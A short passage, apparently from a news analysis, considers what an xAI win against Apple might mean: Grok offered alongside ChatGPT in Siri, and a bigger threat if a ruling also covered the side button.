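If xAI won, Apple might have to let people choose Grok wherever Siri now offers ChatGPT. This would hardly threaten Siri AI, which answers first and passes a question on only when the user wants it to. A ruling that also covered the side button would be a far more serious threat, but xAI's complaint is mainly about the place Apple gave OpenAI, and much less about what Apple reserves for its own products.
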